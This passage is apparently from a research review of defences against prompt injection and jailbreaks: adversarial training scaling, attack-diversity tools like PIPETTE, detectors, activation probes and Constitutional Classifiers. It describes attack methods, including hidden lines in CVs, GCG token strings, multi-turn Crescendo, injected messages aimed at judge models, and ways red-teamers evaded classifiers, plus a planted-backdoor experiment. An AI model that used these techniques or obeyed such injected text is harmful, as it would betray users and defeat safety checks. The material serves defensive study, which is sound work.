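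The logs are worth searching for empty responses, missing tool calls and answers to the wrong question. The recruiter's test set should include CVs with harmless commands, such as "contact my referees", and tasks where the assistant has to act on what a CV contains. Meta-SecAlign reports a test of this kind, in which models were asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out. Its 70B model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model, so training on attacks can also improve how a model handles harmless commands.

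If the trained model is too cautious, the builder may be able to adjust it without retraining. Meta-SecAlign stores its changes separately from the original weights, and a single setting controls how strongly they apply. Turning it down moves the model back towards its original behaviour, but more attacks succeed.

The software around the model also has to label outside text as it was labelled in training. Meta-SecAlign, SecPO and SecOPD put this text in a separate message with its own role, and the model learns to ignore instructions there. If the recruiter's software pastes the CV into the user's message instead, the model has been trained to treat a hidden line in the CV as a request from the recruiter.

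## Whether adversarial training improves with more attacks, compute and model size

Researchers who propose other defences often say that adversarial training needs too much data to scale. In a review of earlier work in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, Fang and Fang (2026) call it "limited by the need for large, diverse adversarial datasets", but they do not test this claim. Large datasets are now easier to build than diverse ones, because automated red-teaming tools can produce thousands of working attacks in one run. Those attacks may add little if most of them repeat the same strategy. A developer can also use more computing power to find stronger attacks and train for longer, or start from a larger model.

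### A larger set of attacks and a weaker agent

He and colleagues compared two red-teaming tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each trains a language model to write injections by rewarding the ones that work. They used the tools to attack two small models on 560 simulated tasks from AgentDyn, then trained each model on every attack that had succeeded against it. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that were not in the training data. One attack was fixed, and the other two were automated searches that could make about 250 attempts at each task.

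The table gives the highest of the three success rates for each trained model. The third tool is the researchers' own.

| Model | Tool | Training tasks breached | Working attacks | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
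| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 2,850 more attacks than RL-Hammer, but the agent trained on PISmith's attacks with reinforcement learning was more vulnerable. It was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a news report on the study. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap, at about 33–63% and 16–43%. Both agents faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but 40 tasks is still a small test.

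PISmith's set gave the worse result in three of the four settings, but this finding rests mostly on a single comparison. On Llama, the results differed by only one and two tasks, and the two sets were almost the same size, so those settings hardly test the effect of more attacks. In the fourth setting, the larger set did better by one task. In the remaining comparison, the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks and the one trained on PISmith's completed 60.8%, so the RL-Hammer agent may have resisted some attacks only because it was less capable.

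The 40 tasks are also atypical, because the researchers chose ones on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. They describe the test as a stress test, so the 47.5% is not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

These results show that training on thousands of extra attacks can bring no visible protection. That doesn't mean a large set does harm, since the researchers' own tool found the most attacks and also gave the best results. He and colleagues think the results differ because some sets contain more strategies than others.

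### Counting strategies instead of attacks

An ordinary red-teaming tool gets the same reward every time a trick works, so it can keep using the same one, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by how unpredictable the text is. RL-Hammer found that its tool could pass its variety check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

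Attackers trained to produce jailbreaks can also settle on a few tactics. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sorted generated attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker model trained alone put 86.3% of its attacks into one tactic. When the researchers trained attacker and defender together, no tactic exceeded 30%, although five of the 35 still accounted for about 99% of the attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trained the two together, but its attacker still settled on a few ways of framing its requests. The researchers suspect that this is why their defender struggled with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training both together may make attacks more varied, but it does not do so reliably.

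PIPETTE rewards new strategies directly. It measures them in four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverted the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. A second model turns each description into a vector (a list of numbers), so that similar descriptions get similar vectors.
3. A method called dictionary learning finds a small set of vectors, 32 in this case, that can be combined to approximate all the descriptions.
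4. When a new attack succeeds, a grader model reads the dictionary entries that match it best and rates how fully they explain it.

In the third step, let the columns of *X* be the descriptions, the columns of *D* the dictionary entries and *Γ* the weights that combine them. The program minimises

½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁.

The first term is large when the dictionary reproduces the descriptions badly, and the second is large when reproducing them takes many entries. A trick reworded a thousand times should need only one entry, and an attack that combines two tricks can use two.

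The grader's rating becomes a score *E* between 0 (the dictionary explains nothing about the attack) and 1 (it explains everything). The tool then earns a bonus of

*s*(1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A working attack with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. Gibberish earns nothing, however original it is. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier descriptions, so a trick soon stops earning much of a bonus.

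To compare the tools, the researchers built a dictionary from each tool's attacks and scored how well it explained a set of fixed attacks held out from all the tools. On Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. On Llama, the scores were 0.35 for RL-Hammer and 0.77 for PIPETTE.

PISmith's score stalled or fell after the first 50 steps. A fall is odd, because a growing collection can't lose a strategy it already contains. The researchers suggest that repeated attacks may have dominated the dictionary. If so, the score can leave out strategies that are present but rare. The researchers have not checked the grader's ratings against human judgements.

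Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. This fits the idea that variety matters but doesn't show that variety was the cause, because PIPETTE also found more attacks, breached more of the training tasks and tried 12 tasks at each step, while the other tools tried four. A cleaner test would train the same model on equally large samples of each tool's attacks. He and colleagues say they have not shown that poor coverage is the only cause.

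The claim that adversarial training needs large, diverse datasets looks only partly right. Training on 2,112 varied attacks was enough to cut Llama's worst case to 5–10%, so the dataset does not have to be enormous. There is better evidence that it needs to be diverse, though only from small tests.

### PIPETTE against new attacks

The complete system also trains the agent to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. It scores individual tokens in the agent's attempts during training. The next table gives success rates on the same 40 tasks for the two automated searches, which revise their attacks in response to what the agent does. The earlier defence is Meta-SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen.

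| Model | Search | No added defence | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 40.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | TAP | 50.0% | not tested | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Genetic search | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

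PIPETTE's range of 0–10% is much lower than the undefended range, but each percentage again comes from 40 tasks. With four successes in 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%, and with none it could be as high as about 7%. The searches used a model with only 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to write the attacks, and gave it no instructions specific to PIPETTE. A stronger search might succeed considerably more often, as a different one did against SecOPD in the SecPO researchers' tests.

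The training did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. Of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 60 before training and 63 after, while Llama completed 39 before and 40 after. Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-20b each completed one fewer after training. Qwen3.6-27B's performance fell more under attack, from 97.5% of users' tasks completed without the defence to 87.5–90% with it.

Most of the protection came from training on the attacks with a simple reward. On Qwen3-4B, rewarding the model for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker cut the fixed attack's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the extra checks and token scores lowered it to 1.4% and raised benign utility from 59.8% to 65.0%. A developer with little time could start with the simple reward and add the rest if the agent becomes less useful.

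The agents had not seen the test tasks in training, but the test environment was partly familiar. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, as well as some similar attacker goals. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, fixed attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on average against each of the four trained models. He and colleagues collected training data by attacking only the original models, so this process could not reveal any weakness that training introduced.

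### When both sides double their compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when defenders and attackers both use more compute. They turned language models into classifiers that give a text one of two labels, such as spam or not spam. An attack succeeded if a short string of added tokens changed a correct label to a wrong one. Most of the results come from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

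Each round of adversarial training had four steps:

1. Attack 200 training texts with GCG, using the current version of the model.
2. Add the results to a pool of attacks from earlier rounds.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from clean texts, with at most 80% from the pool. Favour attacks that are recent or that the model handles badly.
4. Train on these examples and save the new version.

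The attacks became stronger as training went on, from eight search steps to 64. The smallest model was trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to keep total compute similar.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. But attackers could regain some of that success by searching for longer. Their success rate rose smoothly with the compute they used, both before and after adversarial training.

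The researchers then estimated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one text. If *D* is the compute spent on adversarial training and *A* is what the attacker needs, the trend for a given model is roughly

*A* = *kD*ˢ.

The exponent *s* is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean the attacker and defender keep pace. The slope was below 1 for every model size, which favours the attacker.

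Suppose the slope is 0.5. Doubling the adversarial training then multiplies the compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success by 2⁰·⁵, or about 1.41. If the attacker's compute also doubles, it more than covers this increase, so the success rate rises. The defender has to do four times as much training to double the compute the attacker needs, and 1,024 times as much to multiply it by 32.

The slope compares how fast the developer's and attacker's compute grow, not the total compute each uses. The developer trains the model once, while an attacker has to spend compute on each text, unless the same attack works on many. So a defence with a poor slope could still make individual attacks require too much compute to be worthwhile.

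Each model size has its own line, and the lines for larger models favour the defender more. Suppose a larger model takes four times as much compute to attack as a smaller one after the same amount of adversarial training. With a slope of 0.5, the smaller model would need 16 times as much training to catch up. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. This would mainly help companies that keep building larger models.

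Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. The GCG attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and against the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about 50 times smaller.

### The training bill for a larger model

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took more compute. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the published data to see how these two effects combine, and registered the method before looking at the results. For eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale measured the compute needed to reduce GCG's success rate on the spam task to 10% without a noticeable loss of accuracy on clean texts.

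This adversarial training compute grew as *N*⁰·⁶⁰, where *N* is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much, while its pretraining, the initial training on general text, used ten times as much compute. As a result, adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

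This result looks more hopeful than the slope below 1, but it addresses a different question. Canale studied how much compute it takes to resist an attack with a fixed number of search steps, while Howe and colleagues studied what happens as the attacker uses more compute. Adversarial training can come to need less compute relative to pretraining, while attackers whose compute grows as fast as the developer's still succeed more often.

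The exponent of 0.60 may also be too low. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more gradually, which probably inflated the compute they needed. Four of the models followed the same schedule, but their exponent was 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether 0.60 is too low. Compute also appeared to rise faster among the larger models, though this was not statistically significant. On three other tasks the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49.

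The choice of training attack mattered more than any of this. Howe and colleagues also trained some models on strings of random tokens, a much weaker attack than GCG. Canale found that none of those models reached the 10% target. Even in the best cases, GCG succeeded 15–35% of the time, so the extra rounds in this experiment did not make up for weak training attacks.

### Attacks that the training left out

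Howe and colleagues trained their models on attack strings placed at the end of a text, then tested them on different attacks. Against BEAST, a weaker search method that also adds its string at the end, models of all sizes kept their protection. When GCG placed its string 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection, but some of the smaller ones hardly improved with more training. When the string came before the text, no model was reliably protected. They ran this last test only once because it was expensive, but the result fits what happened with SecAlign, which had learned where attacks appeared in its training examples.

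The type of attack also matters. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) estimated the compute an attacker needs to jailbreak a model on half of 200 harmful requests, with at most ten steps per request. They compared GCG with PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, and with a set of ready-made templates. The table shows the estimates for three Qwen2.5 chat models, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

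| Model size | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Increase from smallest to largest | 20 times | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |

Much of GCG's 20-fold increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large, since every step of the search runs the target model more than 100 times. The larger model was also somewhat harder to break, and GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, but the templates still succeeded 94% of the time. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least compute, so the 2.8-fold increase is a better guide to the protection that size gives than the 20-fold one. The models differed in size but not in type of safety training, so the table doesn't show how adversarial training changes with size.

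The same paper compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning against attacks written in ordinary language. After this training, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75% and the templates' rate fell only from 86% to 83%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and the odd token strings that GCG finds. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. Testing the new version only with PAIR would have shown a clear improvement and missed the increased vulnerability to GCG.

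Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters. Adversarial training improved resistance to attacks like those in the training data but did much less against Crescendo, a jailbreak in which the attacker works towards the goal over several turns. Resistance also depended more on how a developer had trained a model than on the model's size.

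Later training for other purposes can undo some of the protection. In both of these studies, models often became easier to jailbreak after general preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. For the Tulu 3 family, GCG's success rate rose from 31% to 52% after this stage. Developers therefore have to repeat the attack tests after every later stage of training, even those unrelated to security.

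One of Canale's own experiments is a more extreme case, in which a small number of training examples with the right information worked better than thousands without it. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in five chat models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour from every model. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five. However, the experiment made removal difficult, because the safety training could not alter the part of the model that held the backdoor. A backdoor also differs from an ordinary prompt attack.

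### From small classifiers to leading models

Howe and colleagues used classifiers because even very small ones do the task well enough to be worth attacking. By contrast, among the Qwen2.5 chat models they tested, only those with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests before any attack. Larger chat models resisted GCG better, but the researchers did not vary the amount of adversarial training these models received. The classifier results therefore apply most directly to small filters that label text.

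The exponent of 0.60 isn't a sound basis for budgeting for a leading model, which is much larger than any of these classifiers, writes open-ended answers and has been through several kinds of safety training. Canale makes no claim about such models. Outsiders usually can't run GCG on a leading model directly, though they may be able to transfer an attack from an open model. In one test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, strings found on a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded 15% of the time against a different model 16 times as large.

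People who attack a commercial assistant also often write ordinary prose, which the classifier experiments did not test. Google's results for Gemini suggest that this difference matters, because the hardened model resisted odd token strings far better than readable attacks, especially with a tool missing from its training examples. A slope measured with GCG, which produces such token strings, could therefore overstate how well adversarial training works against readable attacks.

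PIPETTE is closer to a real product because it trains agents that use tools, and the attacks they face are readable. But its largest model has 27 billion parameters, and He and colleagues did not test how the results change with more compute. None of these experiments separately varied the number of attacks, their variety and the amount of training on a leading model.

Adversarial training protects less well as attacks become less like those in the training data, and this is the finding most likely to apply to leading models. Protection weakened in classifiers when the attack string moved to the front, in small chat models when the attack took several turns, and in Gemini when the tool changed. Agreement across such different systems is better evidence about leading models than a scaling exponent from one family of classifiers.

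A developer can test whether more training attacks would help a model of any size by leaving one attack strategy out of the training data. The developer trains one version of the model on 1,000 attacks, another on 2,000 and a third on 4,000, then attacks each with the missing strategy at several levels of effort. If the attacks' success rate falls with each doubling, more attacks of the same kinds are still useful. If it stays flat, the money is better spent on finding a new strategy.

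## Training a separate detector

A developer can leave the main model unchanged and train a separate detector to recognise attacks. The detector is also trained on examples of attacks, so like an adversarially trained model, it can miss unfamiliar ones. But most detectors are much smaller than the model they protect, and the developer can retrain or replace one without changing that model.

### Scores and thresholds

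To build a detector, a developer collects attacks and harmless texts, labels them, and trains a model to give the attacks higher scores. The detector then flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) built one of the simplest kinds of detector. It reduces a prompt to its main words and adds up a learned weight for each. They trained it on more than 28,000 prompts and tested it on over 2,000 others from the same sources. It classified 93.4% of the test prompts correctly, missing 3.5% of attacks and blocking 13% of harmless prompts. The paper also reports a specificity of 96.5%, but because it counts "harmless" as the positive label, this is the share of attacks caught, not the share of harmless prompts allowed through, as it usually would be.

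Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested another detector at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

For a service that receives 10,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 jailbreaks, the higher threshold would raise 310 fewer false alarms but miss 117 more jailbreaks. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how rare attacks are.

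Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. An increase of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as an increase of ten points in missed attacks.

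A detector's default threshold may be a poor choice. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that one open-source detector caught 63.8% of attacks at its default threshold. At a threshold the researchers calculated, it caught 86.8%, with slightly more false alarms.

### Small classifiers and language models as judges

PromptGuard is a small text classifier from Meta. The original version, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 86 million parameters and looks for both jailbreaks and indirect injections. PIGuard is a similar detector designed to reduce false alarms.

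Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or response breaks any of a list of content rules. Qwen3Guard is a newer model of the same kind. A developer can also ask a general model, such as GPT-5.4, whether a text is harmful.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 of these systems. On plainly worded harmful requests, the best specialised and general models did about equally well. The specialised model Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% and flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, while the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. Qwen3Guard was faster, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b.

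General models did better than dedicated detectors when jailbreaks disguised the requests. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%. The gap in false alarms depends partly on the labels, because Waibl and colleagues disguised harmless requests in the same way and counted flagging them as an error. A company whose customers never write that way might not mind such errors.

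PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, and not all injections are harmful. Both injection datasets were also public, so the specialised detectors may have been trained on some of the test examples.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the results. Fomin tried four prompts with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. With one, the judge caught 11% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. With another, it caught 93% with a false-positive rate of 18.9%.

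A judge model that can follow instructions can also follow those in the text it is judging. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) added a message addressed to the judge to about 210 malicious texts. The share that Qwen2.5-7B missed rose from 71% to 81%, while the share that PromptGuard 2 missed fell from 56% to 4%, presumably because the message looked like an attack.

### Reading the main model's internal states

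A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations the main model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run. The simplest kind multiplies the activations *x*ⱼ for each token by learned weights *w* and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ.

As with perplexity, averaging fails on long texts. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and the threshold is 0. On its own, the request averages 4 and the probe flags it. If it is surrounded by 950 harmless tokens that each score −1, the average is (200 − 950) ÷ 1,000 = −0.75, and the probe doesn't flag it.

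Kramár and colleagues found this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their preferred probe takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. They trained both probes in the table only on shorter texts.

| Error | Simple average | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
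| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The windows almost solved the problem of length but barely helped with newly generated jailbreaks. Taking the highest score can also cause more false alarms on long texts. Another probe that did this flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts.

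The preferred probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a Gemini judge. A company that pays for access to a closed model can't read its activations, but Fomin suggests running a small open model alongside it and applying the probe to the open model's activations.

### Hidden tasks and text removal

DataSentinel tells a language model to repeat a secret code, then gives it the text under inspection. The model should repeat the code unless the text contains an injection, in which case it should follow the injected instruction and omit the code, revealing the attack. The detector works best when its model is easy to hijack, so training makes the model more vulnerable. It alternates between searching for injections that fail to distract the model and training the model to follow them.

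In its developers' tests, *DataSentinel* (2025) had a false-positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. The method works only if the injection sets a different task from the user's. It might therefore miss the hidden line in a CV, because that line keeps the user's task of scoring the CV and only tries to change the score.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results when DataSentinel was used to protect GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Benign utility fell from 81.4% to 36.6%, which the paper attributes to false alarms. Oddly, the agent completed more tasks under two of the attacks (about 62%) than with no attack, so the exact size of the loss is doubtful.

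DataFilter removes injections so that the agent can use the rest of the text. It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to copy out a document without the planted instructions. An early version received only the document and deleted every command, including harmless items on to-do lists. This stopped all the AgentDojo attacks but made the agent less useful, so the final version also receives the user's request.

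The researchers started with about 19,000 harmless documents, each paired with a request. They kept a clean copy of each and made three attacked copies, with the injection at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. In 35% of the attacked copies they cut off some or all of the genuine text, because early versions of the filter tended to add a made-up continuation after deleting an injection.

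| Attack | Without DataFilter | With DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fixed attack on AgentDojo | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written attack aimed at the filter, AgentDojo | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written attacks aimed at the filter, text tasks | 72.2% | 1.0% |
| Automated search using a leading model, AgentDojo | 100% | 83% |

Benign utility fell by only two points, to 79.4%, and the filter added less than 0.6 seconds per task. DataFilter looks close to a complete solution in the first three rows, but the last row comes from an adaptive attacker. Some of the injections that succeeded posed as a necessary step in the user's task.

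### From familiar to unfamiliar attacks

Even a test without an adaptive attacker can be too easy if its examples come from the same sources as the training examples. Rao and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, but their detector could still have learned the style of each source.

Fomin measured this effect using probes on four language models and 18 datasets containing 105,000 texts. In the ordinary test, training and test examples came from the same datasets. In the harder test, Fomin trained the probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Fomin reports AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, where 0.5 is chance. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 in the harder one. Across the four models, the fall was between 0.080 and 0.165.

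The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Other examples from it in training | None in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
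| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The probe's false-positive rate on Enron, a collection of harmless work emails, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that installed this detector on its mail system might have expected the lower rate.

Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, so a detector could often get the right answer by recognising the dataset. This would have been easy, since Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset and it was right 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to be such shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, so the cause of the gap is not settled. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it.

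The averages hide large differences. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks from one unfamiliar dataset of agent injections, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

To test what happens when a threshold set on one kind of text is used on another, Biswas set each detector to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a set of direct injections, then left the threshold unchanged. The first three detectors in the table are small classifiers, and the last is a general model used as a judge.

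| Result | ProtectAI v2 | PromptGuard 2, 86M | PromptGuard 2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Indirect injections with harmful content missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Indirect injections with harmless wording missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |

All four caught most jailbreaks but missed most indirect injections with harmless wording, such as an order to translate the answer. The judge still had an AUC of 0.909 on these injections, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them. ProtectAI's AUC was 0.42, worse than chance, so no threshold could have made it useful.

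The two families of small classifiers failed in different ways. ProtectAI gave harmlessly worded commands an average score of 0.52 on their own but 0.07 inside an ordinary document. PromptGuard 2 scored these commands near zero in both cases and responded more to harmful content.

Biswas also stresses that the detectors rated the missed attacks as almost certainly safe. For the small classifiers, this is largely because an attack counted as missed only if it scored below the classifier's threshold, and all the thresholds were 0.028 or lower.

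### Trigger words

A detector can also learn to react to particular words. *InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced PIGuard under an earlier name, looks for these words by ranking every word by frequency, once in harmless texts and once in attacks, and comparing the two ranks. If "ignore" ranks 3,000th in the harmless texts and 20th in the attacks, the difference of 2,980 marks it as a likely trigger word.

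The researchers then had a language model write harmless sentences containing these words. Some of the sentences make up NotInject, a test of 339 prompts with one, two or three trigger words each. They added others to the detector's training data to teach it that the words alone do not make a text an attack.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite detector flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. For Llama Guard 4, the figures were 0% and 2.7%. In Biswas's tests, ProtectAI flagged 46% of all NotInject prompts, though at an unusually low threshold. A detector that flagged nothing would get a perfect score on NotInject, so these results are useful only alongside the share of attacks each detector missed.

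Detectors that rely on trigger words also miss attacks that lack them. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2 against two versions of the same injections, one of which began with a stock phrase demanding priority. The detector cut the attack success rate from 38.6% to 0.1% when the phrase was present, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% when it was absent.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

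Anthropic's detectors target a narrower category, information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly guard against universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in such a field. One answer is seldom enough to make a weapon. If an attacker needed ten steps and had an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the probability of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

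Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers on each subject. Other programs translated and paraphrased them, applied known jailbreaks and generated new jailbreaks. The researchers added ordinary harmless conversations and trained two classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, a developer can change the list and generate new data.

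The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier learned to predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete one would be harmful. It scores the answer again after every token and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine answered more than six questions at that standard, and none answered more than five in full detail.

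The two most successful methods exploited the scoring as much as the classifiers. Some participants asked vaguer, more innocent questions, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would be unacceptable in a product. The researchers therefore built a second version with a longer list of permitted subjects, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. They tested it on questions about chemical weapons, using jailbreak methods they had left out of training. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. These jailbreaks came from an automated test set, so the researchers had not tested the version with few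 refusals against the 4,720 hours of human attacks.

Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting all improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate. This is encouraging for scalability, although the experiments did not test attacks adapted to each improved classifier.

### A cheaper system that reads both sides

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a long harmless text, which the input classifier missed. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not receive.

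The researchers replaced both classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This took 50% more computation, so they added a smaller model to screen exchanges first and select those that needed a closer look. In the final system, a probe on the main model does this screening. Whenever the probe flags an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it, and the system combines the two scores.

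Human red-teamers attacked all four systems. An attack was high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Check of the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
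| Smaller model first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
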